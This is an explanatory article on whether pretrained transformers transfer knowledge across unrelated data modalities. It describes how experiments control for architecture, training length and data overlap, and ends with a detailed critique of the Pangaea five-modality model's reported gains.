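# Can One Pretrained Model Transfer Knowledge Across Unrelated Kinds of Data? The Evidence on Cross-Modal Generalisation

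## What it means for knowledge to cross from one kind of data to another

Cross-modal generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to use what it learned from one kind of data, or modality, when it works on another. A model would show this ability if training on text made it better at classifying photographs. Researchers used to build a different type of neural network for each modality, so they seldom asked whether knowledge could transfer between them. Today a single design, the transformer, handles text, images, sound and tables, and a network trained on one of these can be adapted to another with small changes. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier training then helps.

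A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight a little to reduce that error. The weights store what the network has learned. So when researchers say that knowledge crosses between modalities, they usually mean that weights adjusted on one kind of data give smaller errors on another.

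### What counts as a modality

Modalities are commonly defined by the senses. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. In its account, modalities range from raw ones close to a sensor, such as a microphone recording, to abstract ones such as language. Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) found problems with such definitions in *What is Multimodality?*. People read both a screenshot of a sentence and a text file of the same sentence with their eyes, but a computer needs quite different programs to read them. Defining modality by computer encoding draws too many distinctions, because a PNG and a JPEG of one photograph would count as two modalities. Their own definition depends on the task and on the units of information that each input supplies.

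For comparing experiments, a modality can be defined simply as a kind of data with its own structure. Text is a sequence of discrete symbols. An image is a grid in which neighbouring values tend to be similar. A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, a table has columns whose order usually doesn't matter, and a graph consists of items and the links between them.

### How a transformer takes in any of them

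A transformer accepts only a collection of tokens, which are vectors, or lists of numbers, of a fixed length. According to *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023), the design works on any data that can be cut into pieces and turned into tokens. The network's input layer turns the pieces into tokens.

*Chronicle* (Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that reads both text and time series. Given the sentence "The river froze overnight.", a program called a tokeniser would split it into perhaps five pieces, four words and a full stop. Each piece has an entry in a fixed vocabulary of 131,072, and the model keeps a table with one row of 1,024 numbers per entry. The input layer looks up the five rows. The numbers in the table start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

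Sixteen days of hourly temperatures make a series of 384 readings. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* that a single reading means little on its own compared with a word, so they grouped neighbouring readings into patches. Chronicle uses patches of 32 readings, which divides this series into twelve. It first rescales the series by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and applying the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that pulls in extreme values. If the mean is 4 degrees and the standard deviation 5, a reading of 14 degrees becomes 2 and then about 1.44. The model appends 96 numbers to each patch to record its place in the series, which readings are missing and which variable it belongs to. A learned matrix then turns each patch's 128 numbers into a vector of 1,024.

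The Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), treats images much as Chronicle treats other kinds of data. It divides a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16. Each square holds 768 numbers (256 pixels times three colours), and a learned matrix maps them to one vector, which in the "Large" version of the model also has 1,024 entries.

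The sentence is now five vectors, the temperature series twelve and the picture 196, and all the vectors have the same length. A transformer treats its tokens as an unordered set, so shuffling the input only shuffles the output. Designers therefore supply information about position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both added a learned vector for each place in the sequence.

The transformer then passes the tokens through a stack of identical blocks. Each block has two stages. In the attention stage, every token's new vector is a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors:

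$$y_n = \sum_{n'} A_{n',n}\, x_{n'}$$

Here $x_{n'}$ is the vector at position $n'$, and the weights $A_{n',n}$ for a given $n$ add up to one. To compute the weights from the data, the network uses learned matrices to derive a "key" and a "query" from each vector. The better the key at $n'$ matches the query at $n$, the larger the weight. In the second stage, a small network, the same at every position, transforms each vector separately. Both stages are defined in the same way whether the vectors represent words, pixels or degrees.

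### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen parts

Pretraining is training a network on a large, general data set before adapting it to a particular task. Fine-tuning is the further training on that task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their largest models on 303 million labelled images, then replaced the output layer with a new one that had an output for each class in the target task, and continued training. The stack of blocks that carries over is called the backbone. When trained only on mid-sized sets such as ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below established image networks of similar size. When pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or outperformed them.

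Fine-tuning can change every weight or leave some frozen at their pretrained values. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) started with GPT-2, a language model, and froze its feedforward layers and its attention layers, which move information between tokens. They trained only the input layer, the output layer, the position vectors and some scaling terms. For a task of classifying small images, these made up about 0.086% of the model's 124 million weights. Freezing is useful in experiments because the frozen weights cannot have learned anything from the new data.

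Even Lu and colleagues had to build a new input layer for each task. GPT-2's input layer is a table with a row for each word piece, so it has none for a patch of pixels. A matrix built for inputs of 128 numbers cannot accept inputs of 768. When the sizes do match, the learned values still don't suit the new data, so a matrix fitted to brightness would not produce meaningful results from temperatures.

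These layers vary widely in size. In Chronicle, the matrix for time series has about 131,000 weights, while the text table has about 134 million of the model's 324 million weights. Quinlan and colleagues say almost all of the parameters serve both modalities, but by this count the shared portion is closer to 60%. The general arrangement is still standard. For example, *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a model for documents, sound and video, has separate input stems for vision and audio that feed one shared transformer.

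Some researchers avoid the new layer by writing a time series as digits and giving it to a language model as ordinary text. *AI Pangaea* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and converts every modality to one common format, so that a single input layer can handle them all.

### Four claims that need separating

Four different statements tend to run together in discussions of this subject:

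- One architecture suits many modalities.
- Weights learned on one modality help on another.
- Pretraining on several modalities helps on one that the pretraining left out.
- Models trained on different modalities come to represent the world alike.

The claim about architecture, that one design can work across modalities, is the easiest to support, because it can be tested by training the design separately on each modality and comparing it with models built for that modality. The Vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, about level with the best image-specific network of 2020, and the time-series forecaster of Nie and colleagues generally beat a simple linear model that had outperformed earlier transformers. The two designs are similar, but the models shared no weights.

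To show that weights transfer, an experimenter needs to compare two networks of identical design, for example one that starts from weights trained on text and one that starts from random weights, and adapt both in the same way to the same image task. A good score from the text-trained network alone proves little, because the design may account for it. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a frozen GPT-2 learned to compare two strings of bits position by position with 100% accuracy, but so did a frozen transformer with random weights. The architecture suited that task, and the language training added nothing measurable. On their other six tasks the language-trained network scored higher, which is evidence of transfer.

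The claim about a left-out modality requires more evidence. The experimenter pretrains a network on several modalities, adapts it to one that was kept out entirely, and compares it with the same network without pretraining. Chang and colleagues did this for audio and for point clouds (sets of points that describe a three-dimensional shape) and reported a gain. This supports the weak form of the claim, but it cannot show that having *several* modalities mattered, since images alone might have supplied all of the benefit to audio. Testing that requires a series of pretraining runs with different numbers of modalities, always excluding the target.

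Claims about shared representation do not involve transfer. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, listed each item's nearest neighbours inside each model, and measured the share of neighbours that appeared in both lists. They found more agreement for more capable language models. Later work has narrowed the claim. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that image and text models share broad categories but differ on the fine detail within them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the effects of model size and found that agreement about local neighbourhoods survived while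 most of the apparent global convergence disappeared.

The architecture claim can be true while the other three are false. One transformer trained on photographs and another trained on electricity demand might each beat every specialist model, yet pretraining on either kind of data, alone or as part of a mixture, need not help with the other, and the two models' internal vectors need not share any structure. The other three claims can also hold or fail separately. Two networks can arrange the same items similarly using quite different weights, so that copying the weights gives no head start. Language-trained weights might help on images simply because, for example, their numerical scale lets further training run smoothly. A network pretrained on images might do well on audio, but adding tables to the training mixture might make it worse, which is an instance of negative transfer.

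### What "unrelated" can mean

Data sets are unrelated in the weakest sense when their items are unpaired, meaning that no photograph in one belongs to any recording or sentence in the other. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used such data, which they call irrelevant, in *Multimodal Pathway*. They improved an image recogniser by adding weights from models trained only on video, audio or point clouds. They trained those models without labels because the label lists of two data sets might overlap. This is a sensible precaution, but unpaired data can still overlap in content. A photograph collection full of dogs and a sound collection full of barking share a subject, even if no photograph is paired with a recording.

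Data can also be unrelated in a stronger sense, by having different subject matter, and in a third sense, by having different statistical structure. Two kinds of data can differ in one of these ways without differing in the other. English prose and protein sequences have no subject in common, but both are strings of discrete units in which order matters. Lu and colleagues found that a frozen language model scored 12.7% on a protein classification task, against 7.5% for a frozen image model, and suggested that proteins have something like a grammar. Photographs and written descriptions of birds share a subject but have very different structures. Transfer is most surprising when the data are unrelated in all three senses, and a paper that describes its data only as "unpaired" has established just one of them.

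### An unseen data set is not an unseen modality

*A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) formalises the distinction by defining a domain as a feature space $\mathcal{X}$, the set of possible inputs, together with a probability distribution $P(x)$ over it. Moving to a new data set of the same kind changes only $P(x)$, whereas moving from text to images changes $\mathcal{X}$ itself, which is a different kind of problem.

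Transfer between subjects is most easily confused with transfer between modalities in forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reviews models that forecast a new series from its history without re-estimating any parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting. A model trained on electricity demand that predicts hospital admissions this way is useful, but it has stayed within one modality because both are time series.

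The formal line between kinds of data does not always match the practical one. Two tables with different columns have different feature spaces, though most people would call both of them tables. Zhang and colleagues converted each sound clip into a spectrogram, a chart of 128 time steps by 128 frequency bands, and cut it into 16-by-16 patches as if it were a greyscale picture. Audio in that form is nominally a new modality for a network pretrained on images, but the format is fairly familiar, so results on "unseen" audio are somewhat weaker evidence of transfer across modalities.

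Researchers can test a model on an unseen data set without further training, but they can rarely do so on an unseen modality, because the new input layer has to learn its weights from the target data. Part of the final score then comes from that training, so the results are hard to trust without a control that measures how much.

### Matched pairs, where transfer is expected

Transfer is easy to explain when the data come in pairs. CLIP, a 2021 model of images and text, was trained on pictures with their captions, and its training rewarded it for placing each picture's vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Text helps its image recognition because it was trained to connect the two. Bao and colleagues call such pairs co-occurrence data and describe them as a bridge between source and target. As expected, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors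 agree with language models more closely than those of other vision models do.

Large joint-training experiments also often include paired data that links the modalities. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study led from Meta, found that adding plain text to the training mixture improved a model's understanding of images, but the images came from a collection of roughly 350 million image–text pairs. The gains are real, but because the pairs already connect images to text, they are weaker evidence of transfer between unrelated kinds of data than the term "cross-modal transfer" might suggest.

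Without paired examples, no term in the training error connects a photograph to a sentence, so one modality can only benefit the other through weights that both use. Quinlan and colleagues relied on shared weights in this way for nearly all of Chronicle's pretraining, in which each batch held only text or only time series. They mixed the two within a sequence only in a short final stage, and then for 5% of the time-series tokens.

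## How experiments separate pretraining from architecture

A model's score on a new modality depends on its pretraining, its architecture, its new input and output layers, the amount of target data and how carefully it was tuned. To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers compare the model with a second one that differs in only one respect.

### The same network with random weights

The most direct comparison is the random-weights control, which trains the pretrained network and an identical one with random starting weights on the target task in the same way. Giving both networks the same number of training steps can be unfair, because the one that starts from random weights has more to learn. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained object detectors on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. After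 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 on a standard precision measure and the random-weights one 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3. Both detectors worked only with images, so the experiment did not test cross-modal transfer, but a text-to-image comparison that stopped at the short schedule would also be unfair to the random-weights network.

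One remedy is to match the models' total training, including pretraining, but whether the totals match depends on the unit. A pretrained detector fine-tuned for 180,000 steps has processed about 131 million images (100 passes through ImageNet, then 24 through COCO), while a detector trained from random weights for 540,000 steps has processed 8.5 million (72 passes through COCO). But COCO images are much larger, so the two detectors have processed similar numbers of pixels, roughly 9.5 trillion and 9.1 trillion.

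*Multimodal Flow* (2026), which presents a model of text and images, gives the pretrained model and the random-weights control the same total number of training tokens. The pretrained model gets 150 billion tokens of pretraining and 5 billion of fine-tuning on the target data, while the control gets all 155 billion from the target data. This is a demanding control, since the random-weights model trains on 31 times as many target tokens. If the pretrained model still does better, extra training can't be the reason. If it does worse, the target data may have been more useful per token than the pretraining data. The control is also impractical where target data are scarce, because the network would train on the same few examples until it memorised them.

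When the random-weights network catches up, pretraining has saved time without improving the result. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that fine-tuning and training from scratch ended at similar accuracy on a set of car pictures and a set of aircraft pictures. Across the paper's data sets, fine-tuning reached a fixed level of performance about 17 times faster than training from scratch.

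Pretrained weights may outperform random ones partly because their numerical scale and spread happen to suit further training, and not only because of the knowledge they hold. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to forecasting and acknowledge that they did not fully separate this effect from the structure learned from text. A stricter control would use random weights whose scale matches that of the pretrained weights in each layer.

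### Taking the backbone out

The removal control tests whether a system needs its pretrained backbone. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, applied three versions of it to three forecasters built around language models. In one version, they passed the input tokens straight to the final layer. In the other two, they replaced the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, which they trained from random weights along with the rest of the system. Removing the language model cut one forecaster from about 180 million parameters to between 8 and 14 million.

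If the system does as well without its backbone, the backbone was unnecessary for that test, whatever it had learned. If the full system does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the gain may come from pretraining or merely from having many more layers. The choice of test also matters a lot, since a small and regular data set may be too simple for a large backbone to help. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier removal experiments in forecasting.

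### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter freezes a language model's backbone, trains new input and output layers for an image task, and then runs both controls. Every number in this table is invented, and higher scores are better.

| System | Backbone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | pretrained on text, frozen | 80 |
| B | random weights, frozen | 70 |
| C | removed | 76 |

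Comparing A with B suggests that pretraining adds 10 points, while comparing A with C suggests it adds 4. B scores 6 points below C because its frozen random layers scramble the input, and the few trainable weights around them cannot fully undo the damage. C has no such layers. So 6 of the 10 points come from the harm done by B's frozen random backbone, and a paper that reported only A and B would overstate the benefit of pretraining.

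The remaining 4 points don't measure transfer alone, because A has a large backbone and C has none. It would help to add a system D, whose backbone starts from random weights but can be trained. If D scored 79, a large network trained on the target data alone would come within a point of A. Unfreezing A's backbone as well would make the two systems differ only in their starting weights.

The pattern occurs in practice. Qiu and colleagues tested their forecasters on 17 data sets with a pretrained backbone, a backbone with random weights, and no backbone. By mean absolute error, the frozen random backbone did worse than no backbone on all 17. When they let the backbone train, this order mostly reversed.

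### Frozen and trainable backbones

The layers around a frozen backbone still learn from the target task, and they can do more than translate between the data and the backbone. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) studies fixed networks that can imitate another transformer when its description is supplied through the input layer, and draws on earlier evidence that random transformers already have many capabilities of language models. Lu and colleagues' frozen random transformer, which compared bit strings perfectly, is a small example of this. A frozen random backbone is therefore a poor stand-in for "no knowledge", because it can be harmful, as in the invented example, or surprisingly useful.

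A trainable backbone avoids that difficulty, but with enough target data, training can overwrite what the network learned before, and the pretrained and randomly initialised versions may end up performing equally well. Whether such an experiment finds transfer therefore depends heavily on how much target data it uses.

Roger and colleagues compared four ways of adapting a pretrained model: training every weight, training only the input and output layers, adding small trainable matrices to the frozen attention layers (LoRA), and combining LoRA with trainable input and output layers. This shows how much of a pretrained network has to change before it is useful. To estimate the gain from pretraining, they compared each setting with the same baseline, a model that started from random weights and was trained in full. Freezing random layers would have weakened the baseline and inflated the gain.

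Comparing frozen and trainable systems isolates the effect of freezing only if nothing else differs between them. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the frozen systems first matched the time series to the language model's word vectors, while the trainable systems fed the series in directly. A difference in results between the two groups could come from freezing or from the input method.

### Controlling what the network has seen

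Other experiments vary the pretraining data instead of the backbone, for example by leaving out modalities. Chang and colleagues left out audio and point clouds, and also pretrained on every combination of the remaining five modalities to learn whether pretraining on more modalities helps.

However, adding a modality usually also adds data. Chang and colleagues' collection holds a little over a million images, nearly a million graph samples and 16 million table samples, so adding tables to a mixture of images and graphs raises the number of available samples from about 2 million to 18 million. A better score could come from the greater variety of data or the greater quantity. Holding the total number of samples fixed would separate the two effects, but would give each modality a smaller share.

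The pretraining data may also contain some of the modality it is meant to leave out. Web text, for example, includes code, tables and columns of numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code, and devoted an appendix to the concern that the text already included a little Python.

A real gain from pretraining on another modality may still be small compared with the gain from the same amount of pretraining on the target modality, so a model pretrained on the target modality is a useful baseline. Hernandez and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested pretraining on text alone against pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python. Before any fine-tuning, adding the code was worth only about ten times as much Python data, and they concluded that training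 on Python itself was much better than training on other programming languages. This baseline requires a large body of target data, and people often want cross-modal transfer because they don't have one.

A third design keeps the amount of target data fixed and adds other data. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) fixes the text at 250 billion tokens and adds multimodal tokens in varying ratios, so total computation grows and doubles at a ratio of one to one. If text performance holds steady, the added data did not harm it at that model size, but this does not show that the extra computation was worthwhile.

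*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trains models on combinations of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text tokens with the same range of multimodal tokens. Comparing the models trained on 50 billion text tokens shows the effect of adding multimodal data to a fixed amount of text. Comparing a model trained on only 100 billion text tokens with one trained on 50 billion of each kind shows whether a mixture beats text alone at equal total size. Adding multimodal data can improve a model but still help less than adding the same amount of text.

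### Specialist baselines

A pretrained network may beat its random-weights version by a wide margin but still lose to a standard method for the modality. In that case the transfer is real but of little practical use. Papers therefore also report results for specialists, which are models built for one kind of data. Beating a specialist is not evidence of transfer, because it differs from the pretrained network in design, size and training.

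The comparison also depends on how carefully the specialist baseline is run. Chang and colleagues ran a standard decision-tree method for tables at its default settings and copied some other baseline scores from earlier papers. Copied scores can be very misleading. When Tan and colleagues reran one language-model forecaster on weekly influenza data with its original code and settings, they got a mean squared error of 2.017, while the original paper reported 1.435. Their version with a single attention layer in place of the language model scored 1.789, so the language model does better only if the published score is used.

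### Ways of stating the gain

Relative gain expresses an improvement as a share of the baseline's score. For a baseline score $x_0$ and a new score $x$, it is

$$\frac{x - x_0}{x_0}$$

for measures such as accuracy, where higher is better, and $(x_0 - x)/x_0$ for errors. In the invented example, A's relative gain is 14.3% over B and 5.3% over C. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. If accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, the relative gain is about 1%, but the error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, a relative gain of 50%. An average over many tasks, some scored by accuracy and others by squared error, mixes these two scales.

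A min-max normalised score rescales a group of results so that the worst becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

$$\frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

Min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest score on each task to 0 and the highest to 1, puts different tasks on one chart but hides the size of the differences. Accuracies of 90.0 and 90.2 become 0 and 1, and so do accuracies of 40 and 80. If a third system scored 85, the 90.0 would move from 0 to 0.96, though the system itself had not changed. When all the results are nearly equal, the rescaling stretches random variation to fill the whole range, so the chart may show a steep climb where the raw scores are almost flat. Chang and colleagues plot scores of this kind against the number of pretraining modalities.

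Effective data transfer, written $D_T$, gives the gain in units of training. It is the number of times more training the random-weights model needs to reach the same error $\ell$ as the pretrained one:

$$D_T(\ell) = \frac{\text{training needed from random weights to reach } \ell}{\text{training needed from pretrained weights to reach } \ell}$$

If a pretrained model reaches an error of 0.30 after 1 million tokens and a random-weights model reaches it after 7 million, $D_T$ is 7 when expressed as a ratio. Hernandez and colleagues introduced $D_T$ as a difference, the additional target data that a model trained from scratch would need, which is 6 million tokens in this example. Roger and colleagues plot it as a multiple of training steps but define it as a difference in their appendix. Readers can't interpret a value of $D_T$ without knowing which version it is.

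The two groups also measured different things. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data sets of many sizes and stopped each at its best point, so their figure is the amount of data that pretraining replaces. Roger and colleagues read their values off a single training curve, which shows how many training steps pretraining saves.

The value of pretraining depends on the error level and the amount of fine-tuning data. For a model of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining on text had the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by about 1,000. By their fitted formula, each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data cuts that multiple by a factor of about 6.6. When fine-tuning data was plentiful, their small pretrained models performed worse than those trained from scratch, an effect called negative transfer.

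Sometimes $D_T$ has no finite value. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasters trained from random weights stopped improving while pretrained ones continued to improve, which implies that no amount of further training would have closed the gap. This holds only if the random-weights models had reached their limit. A training schedule that shrinks each weight adjustment towards zero will flatten any curve, and He and colleagues' detectors seemed to have levelled off at 36.8 until a longer schedule took them to 41.3.

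### Whether a gap is real

A model's score depends partly on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, because the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose three runs of system A score 77, 80 and 83, and three runs of C score 73, 76 and 79. The averages still differ by 4, but a comparison of one run each could put C ahead, 79 to 77. Riachi and colleagues used three seeds, while Roger and colleagues list one.

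Small test sets also make scores uncertain. If the invented scores were accuracies on 100 test items, each would have a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the gap between A and C. On 10,000 items, the standard error would be 0.4 points. Tan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals obtained by bootstrapping (resampling the results many times at random). In some cases the version with the language model scored best, but its interval overlapped heavily with that of the version without it. Overlap alone does not prove that two systems are equal. Comparing them item by item is a more sensitive test, because both tend to fail on the same items.

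Unequal tuning can create a gap between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch, because the learning rate, batch size and similar settings that suit one often don't suit the other. Riachi and colleagues varied four such settings, with 72 possible combinations, for both pretrained and random starting weights, and the pretrained model did better under most of them. Other studies used settings chosen for only one side. Hernandez and colleagues used settings chosen for training language models from scratch, which probably understated the benefit of pretraining. Tan and colleagues kept the settings that the original developers had chosen for the versions with a language model. This should have favoured the language model, so it is stronger evidence against the language model's usefulness when the version without it did better.

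Overlap between pretraining data and test data is harder to catch, because the random-weights control cannot reveal it. If the pretraining set included the test items or near-copies of them, the pretrained network could outperform the random-weights network for that reason alone, and the gap would look like transfer. Public repositories make this a real risk. Chang and colleagues took both their 243 pretraining tables and their 24 test tables from OpenML, a public collection of data sets. Qiu and colleagues kept seven data sets entirely out of training on time series, which guards against overlap at that stage but not in the text used to pretrain the language model.

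Accuracy on the training data cannot settle any of these questions, because a large network can memorise its training examples, including their errors, and still do badly on new ones. Chang and colleagues found that larger versions of their model reached lower loss faster but were more prone to overfitting on small data sets. Pretrained networks often fit the training data sooner than networks that start from random weights, which shows that they are easier to train. Testing whether they also generalise better requires held-out data that the experimenter has not used to decide when to stop training or which run to report.

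## One network pretrained on five kinds of data: the Pangaea experiment

The Pangaea project brings most of these comparisons together. Chang and colleagues, who work at Huawei and two universities in Beijing, pretrained one transformer of about 20 million parameters on text, tables, images, graphs and time series. They fine-tuned it on 45 tasks, trained an identical network from random weights on the same tasks, and compared both with a specialist model for each kind of data. Five of the 45 tasks use audio or point clouds, which were not in the pretraining data.

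On average, Pangaea scored 5.4% above the random-weights control and 7.5% above the specialists. On the audio and point-cloud tasks, the reported gain over the control was 6.5%. All three are relative gains, and they look rather different alongside the individual scores.

### Data as a set of triplets

Chang and colleagues start from the idea that any data consist of numbers and the relations between them, which together form a weighted graph. Each number is a vertex, and a weighted edge between two vertices records how the two numbers are related. The researchers split the graph into triplets $(u, e_{uv}, v)$, each holding two values and the edge that joins them. The order of the triplets does not matter, which suits a transformer's unordered tokens.

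Making a triplet for every pair of numbers would be impossible in practice. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs. In the working version, each half of a triplet is therefore a vector of several numbers, and which numbers it contains depends on the modality.

| Modality | One sample | The two halves of a triplet | Triplets per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
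| Table | a row with $d$ columns | two random selections of $d/2$ columns | $d$ |
| Time series | 256 readings | two successive runs of 16 readings | 8 |
| Image | 224 × 224 pixels, three colours | two neighbouring patches | 196 |
| Graph | an item and 32 of its neighbours | the item's features and one neighbour's | 32 |
| Text | 512 word pieces | two successive word pieces | 256 |
| Audio (fine-tuning only) | a 512 × 128 spectrogram | two neighbouring patches | 256 |
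| Point cloud (fine-tuning only) | $g$ groups of nearby points | two groups | $g/2$ |

The halves differ in length, so the model pads each one with zeros until it has 384 entries and joins the two into a vector of 768. A single matrix $W$, the same for every modality, turns this into a vector of 512. The model then adds a record of where the numbers came from:

$$t_j = W\,[x_1 ; x_2] + \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{k \in I_j} E_k + p_j$$

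Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the padded halves of triplet $j$, and $I_j$ lists the original positions of their contents, such as time steps or patch numbers. $E$ is a learned table of 1,000 rows, and the model averages the rows listed in $I_j$. The vector $p_j$ marks the triplet's position in the sample. Elsewhere in the paper, Chang and colleagues describe $p_j$ as a rotary embedding, which would rotate vectors inside the attention stage instead of adding a vector to the token.

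Chang and colleagues argue that this shared input layer makes modality-specific components unnecessary, but their method has exceptions. Word pieces have no numerical value, so the model looks each one up in a table with 256 numbers per entry. The tokeniser comes from BERT, a 2018 language model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, so this table would hold nearly 8 million weights, a large share of a 20-million-parameter model. Point clouds also need an extra learned layer.

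Tables raise a different problem. The two halves of a table triplet together contain as many entries as the row has columns. If they cover every column once, the average over $I_j$ is the same for every triplet, however the columns are divided. The token would then not indicate which column a value came from, unless the program uses the same random split every time. Chang and colleagues do not say whether it does.

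### One time series, step by step

Given a window of 256 hourly temperatures, for example, the program normalises the readings over the whole window, then cuts them into eight stretches of 32. Triplet 1 covers readings 0 to 31, with readings 0 to 15 as its first half and 16 to 31 as its second. Triplet 2 begins at reading 32, triplet 3 at 64, and triplet 8 at 224.

Padding adds 368 zeros to each 16-reading half. Of the 768 numbers that reach the shared matrix, only 32 are temperatures, in positions 0 to 15 and 384 to 399. A time series therefore uses 16,384 of the matrix's 393,216 weights, about 4%, while images use all of them. Any exchange between the two kinds of data at this stage has to pass through the weights they share, which apply to only a small part of each image patch.

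For the first triplet's position record, the model averages rows 0 to 31 of its table to get one vector of 512 numbers. The second triplet uses rows 32 to 63, and so on. The model then adds each triplet's three vectors to get one token, so the 256 temperatures become eight tokens.

The "edge" in this example only gives the positions of the two halves in the series. Each triplet is in effect a patch of 32 readings, the patch length Quinlan and colleagues chose for Chronicle. An image triplet likewise covers 768 numbers, as many as one of the Vision Transformer's 16-by-16 squares. Only the graph triplets, which pair an item with a linked neighbour, depend much on the idea of a weighted graph. For images and time series, the main novelty is padding everything to one width and multiplying it by one matrix.

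### Pretraining by reconstruction

During pretraining, the program damages each sample and the network tries to restore it. The kind of damage depends on the modality:

- In tables, time series and graphs, the program sets 10% of the values to zero and adds random noise to the rest.
- In text, it hides 15% of the word pieces.
- In images, it replaces 75% of the triplets, 147 of the 196, with a single learned placeholder.

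The tokens then pass through eight transformer blocks, with an extra "pretraining token" at the front of every sequence. For tables, time series and graphs, an output network rebuilds the entire original sample from the final vector at that token's position, so a single vector must encode a series of 256 temperatures. For images and text, the network rebuilds each hidden piece from the final vector at that piece's position. The training error is the squared difference for numbers and, for words, cross-entropy, which is higher when the network gives the right word less probability.

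Each sample contains only one modality and has no paired item in another. Chang and colleagues averaged the training errors of the five modalities and adjusted the weights once for all of them. When they instead adjusted the weights for each modality in turn, training error fell more slowly. The full run took about 55 hours on 64 Huawei processors. Its 240,000 steps of 4,096 samples used about 983 million samples in total, about 35 times the size of the collection.

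For each of the 45 tasks, the researchers replaced the output network with a new one and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model, starting from the other pretrained weights. "One model" refers to this shared starting point, since no single set of weights performs all the tasks.

### What the 296 data sets contain

The collection holds about 28 million samples in 296 data sets, but their distribution is lopsided.

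| Modality | Data sets | Samples (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 243 | 16.0 |
| Text | 1 | 6.5 |
| Time series | 48 | 3.5 |
| Images | 1 | 1.3 |
| Graphs | 3 | 0.9 |

All the images come from ImageNet and all the text from English Wikipedia. The tables cover subjects from diamond prices to forest fires, though 20 of the 243 belong to one collection about volcanoes. Tables make up 57% of the samples, but a table row is shorter than a passage of text. The Wikipedia text contains about 1.65 billion triplets, the images 251 million and the time series 28 million. The total of 296 data sets therefore mainly reflects the variety of the tables.

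### The 45 tasks

Chang and colleagues report one score per task for each of Pangaea, the random-weights control and the specialist. Pangaea matches or beats both on every task. The table below gives the average relative gains by type of task, calculated from these scores.

| Type of task | Tasks | Gain over random weights | Gain over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table classification | 11 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
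| Table regression (predicting a number) | 13 | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Time-series forecasting | 6 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Images | 3 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Text | 4 | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Graphs | 3 | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| Audio | 2 | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Point clouds | 3 | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The 13 table regression tasks contribute about 63% of the average gain over random weights, partly because the researchers scored them by mean squared error. Squaring makes the same improvement look roughly twice as large. For example, a 12.6% cut in squared error is about a 6.5% cut in the typical size of an error. One of these tasks, Pol, shows a 40% gain because its error fell from 0.005 to 0.003. With errors that small, rounding to three decimals alone could move the gain by 15 points or more in either direction.

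The median gain over random weights is 2.7%, half the reported average. On ten of the 45 tasks it is below 1%, and on the Weather forecasting set both networks have a printed error of 0.166. Chang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether gaps of a few thousandths would appear again in a second run. Still, if pretraining did nothing, the control should have done better on a fair number of the 45 tasks, and it never did.

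Chang and colleagues do not report the learning rates or the number of fine-tuning steps for either network, so a short schedule may have inflated the gains, as it did in He and colleagues' detector experiments.

For 40 of the 45 tasks, the pretraining collection included data of the same modality. Pretraining on 16 million table rows ought to make a network better at tables, and ImageNet pretraining has helped image classifiers for years. These 40 comparisons show that Pangaea's pretraining works, but they cannot show that knowledge transferred between modalities. Only the five audio and point-cloud tasks test that directly.

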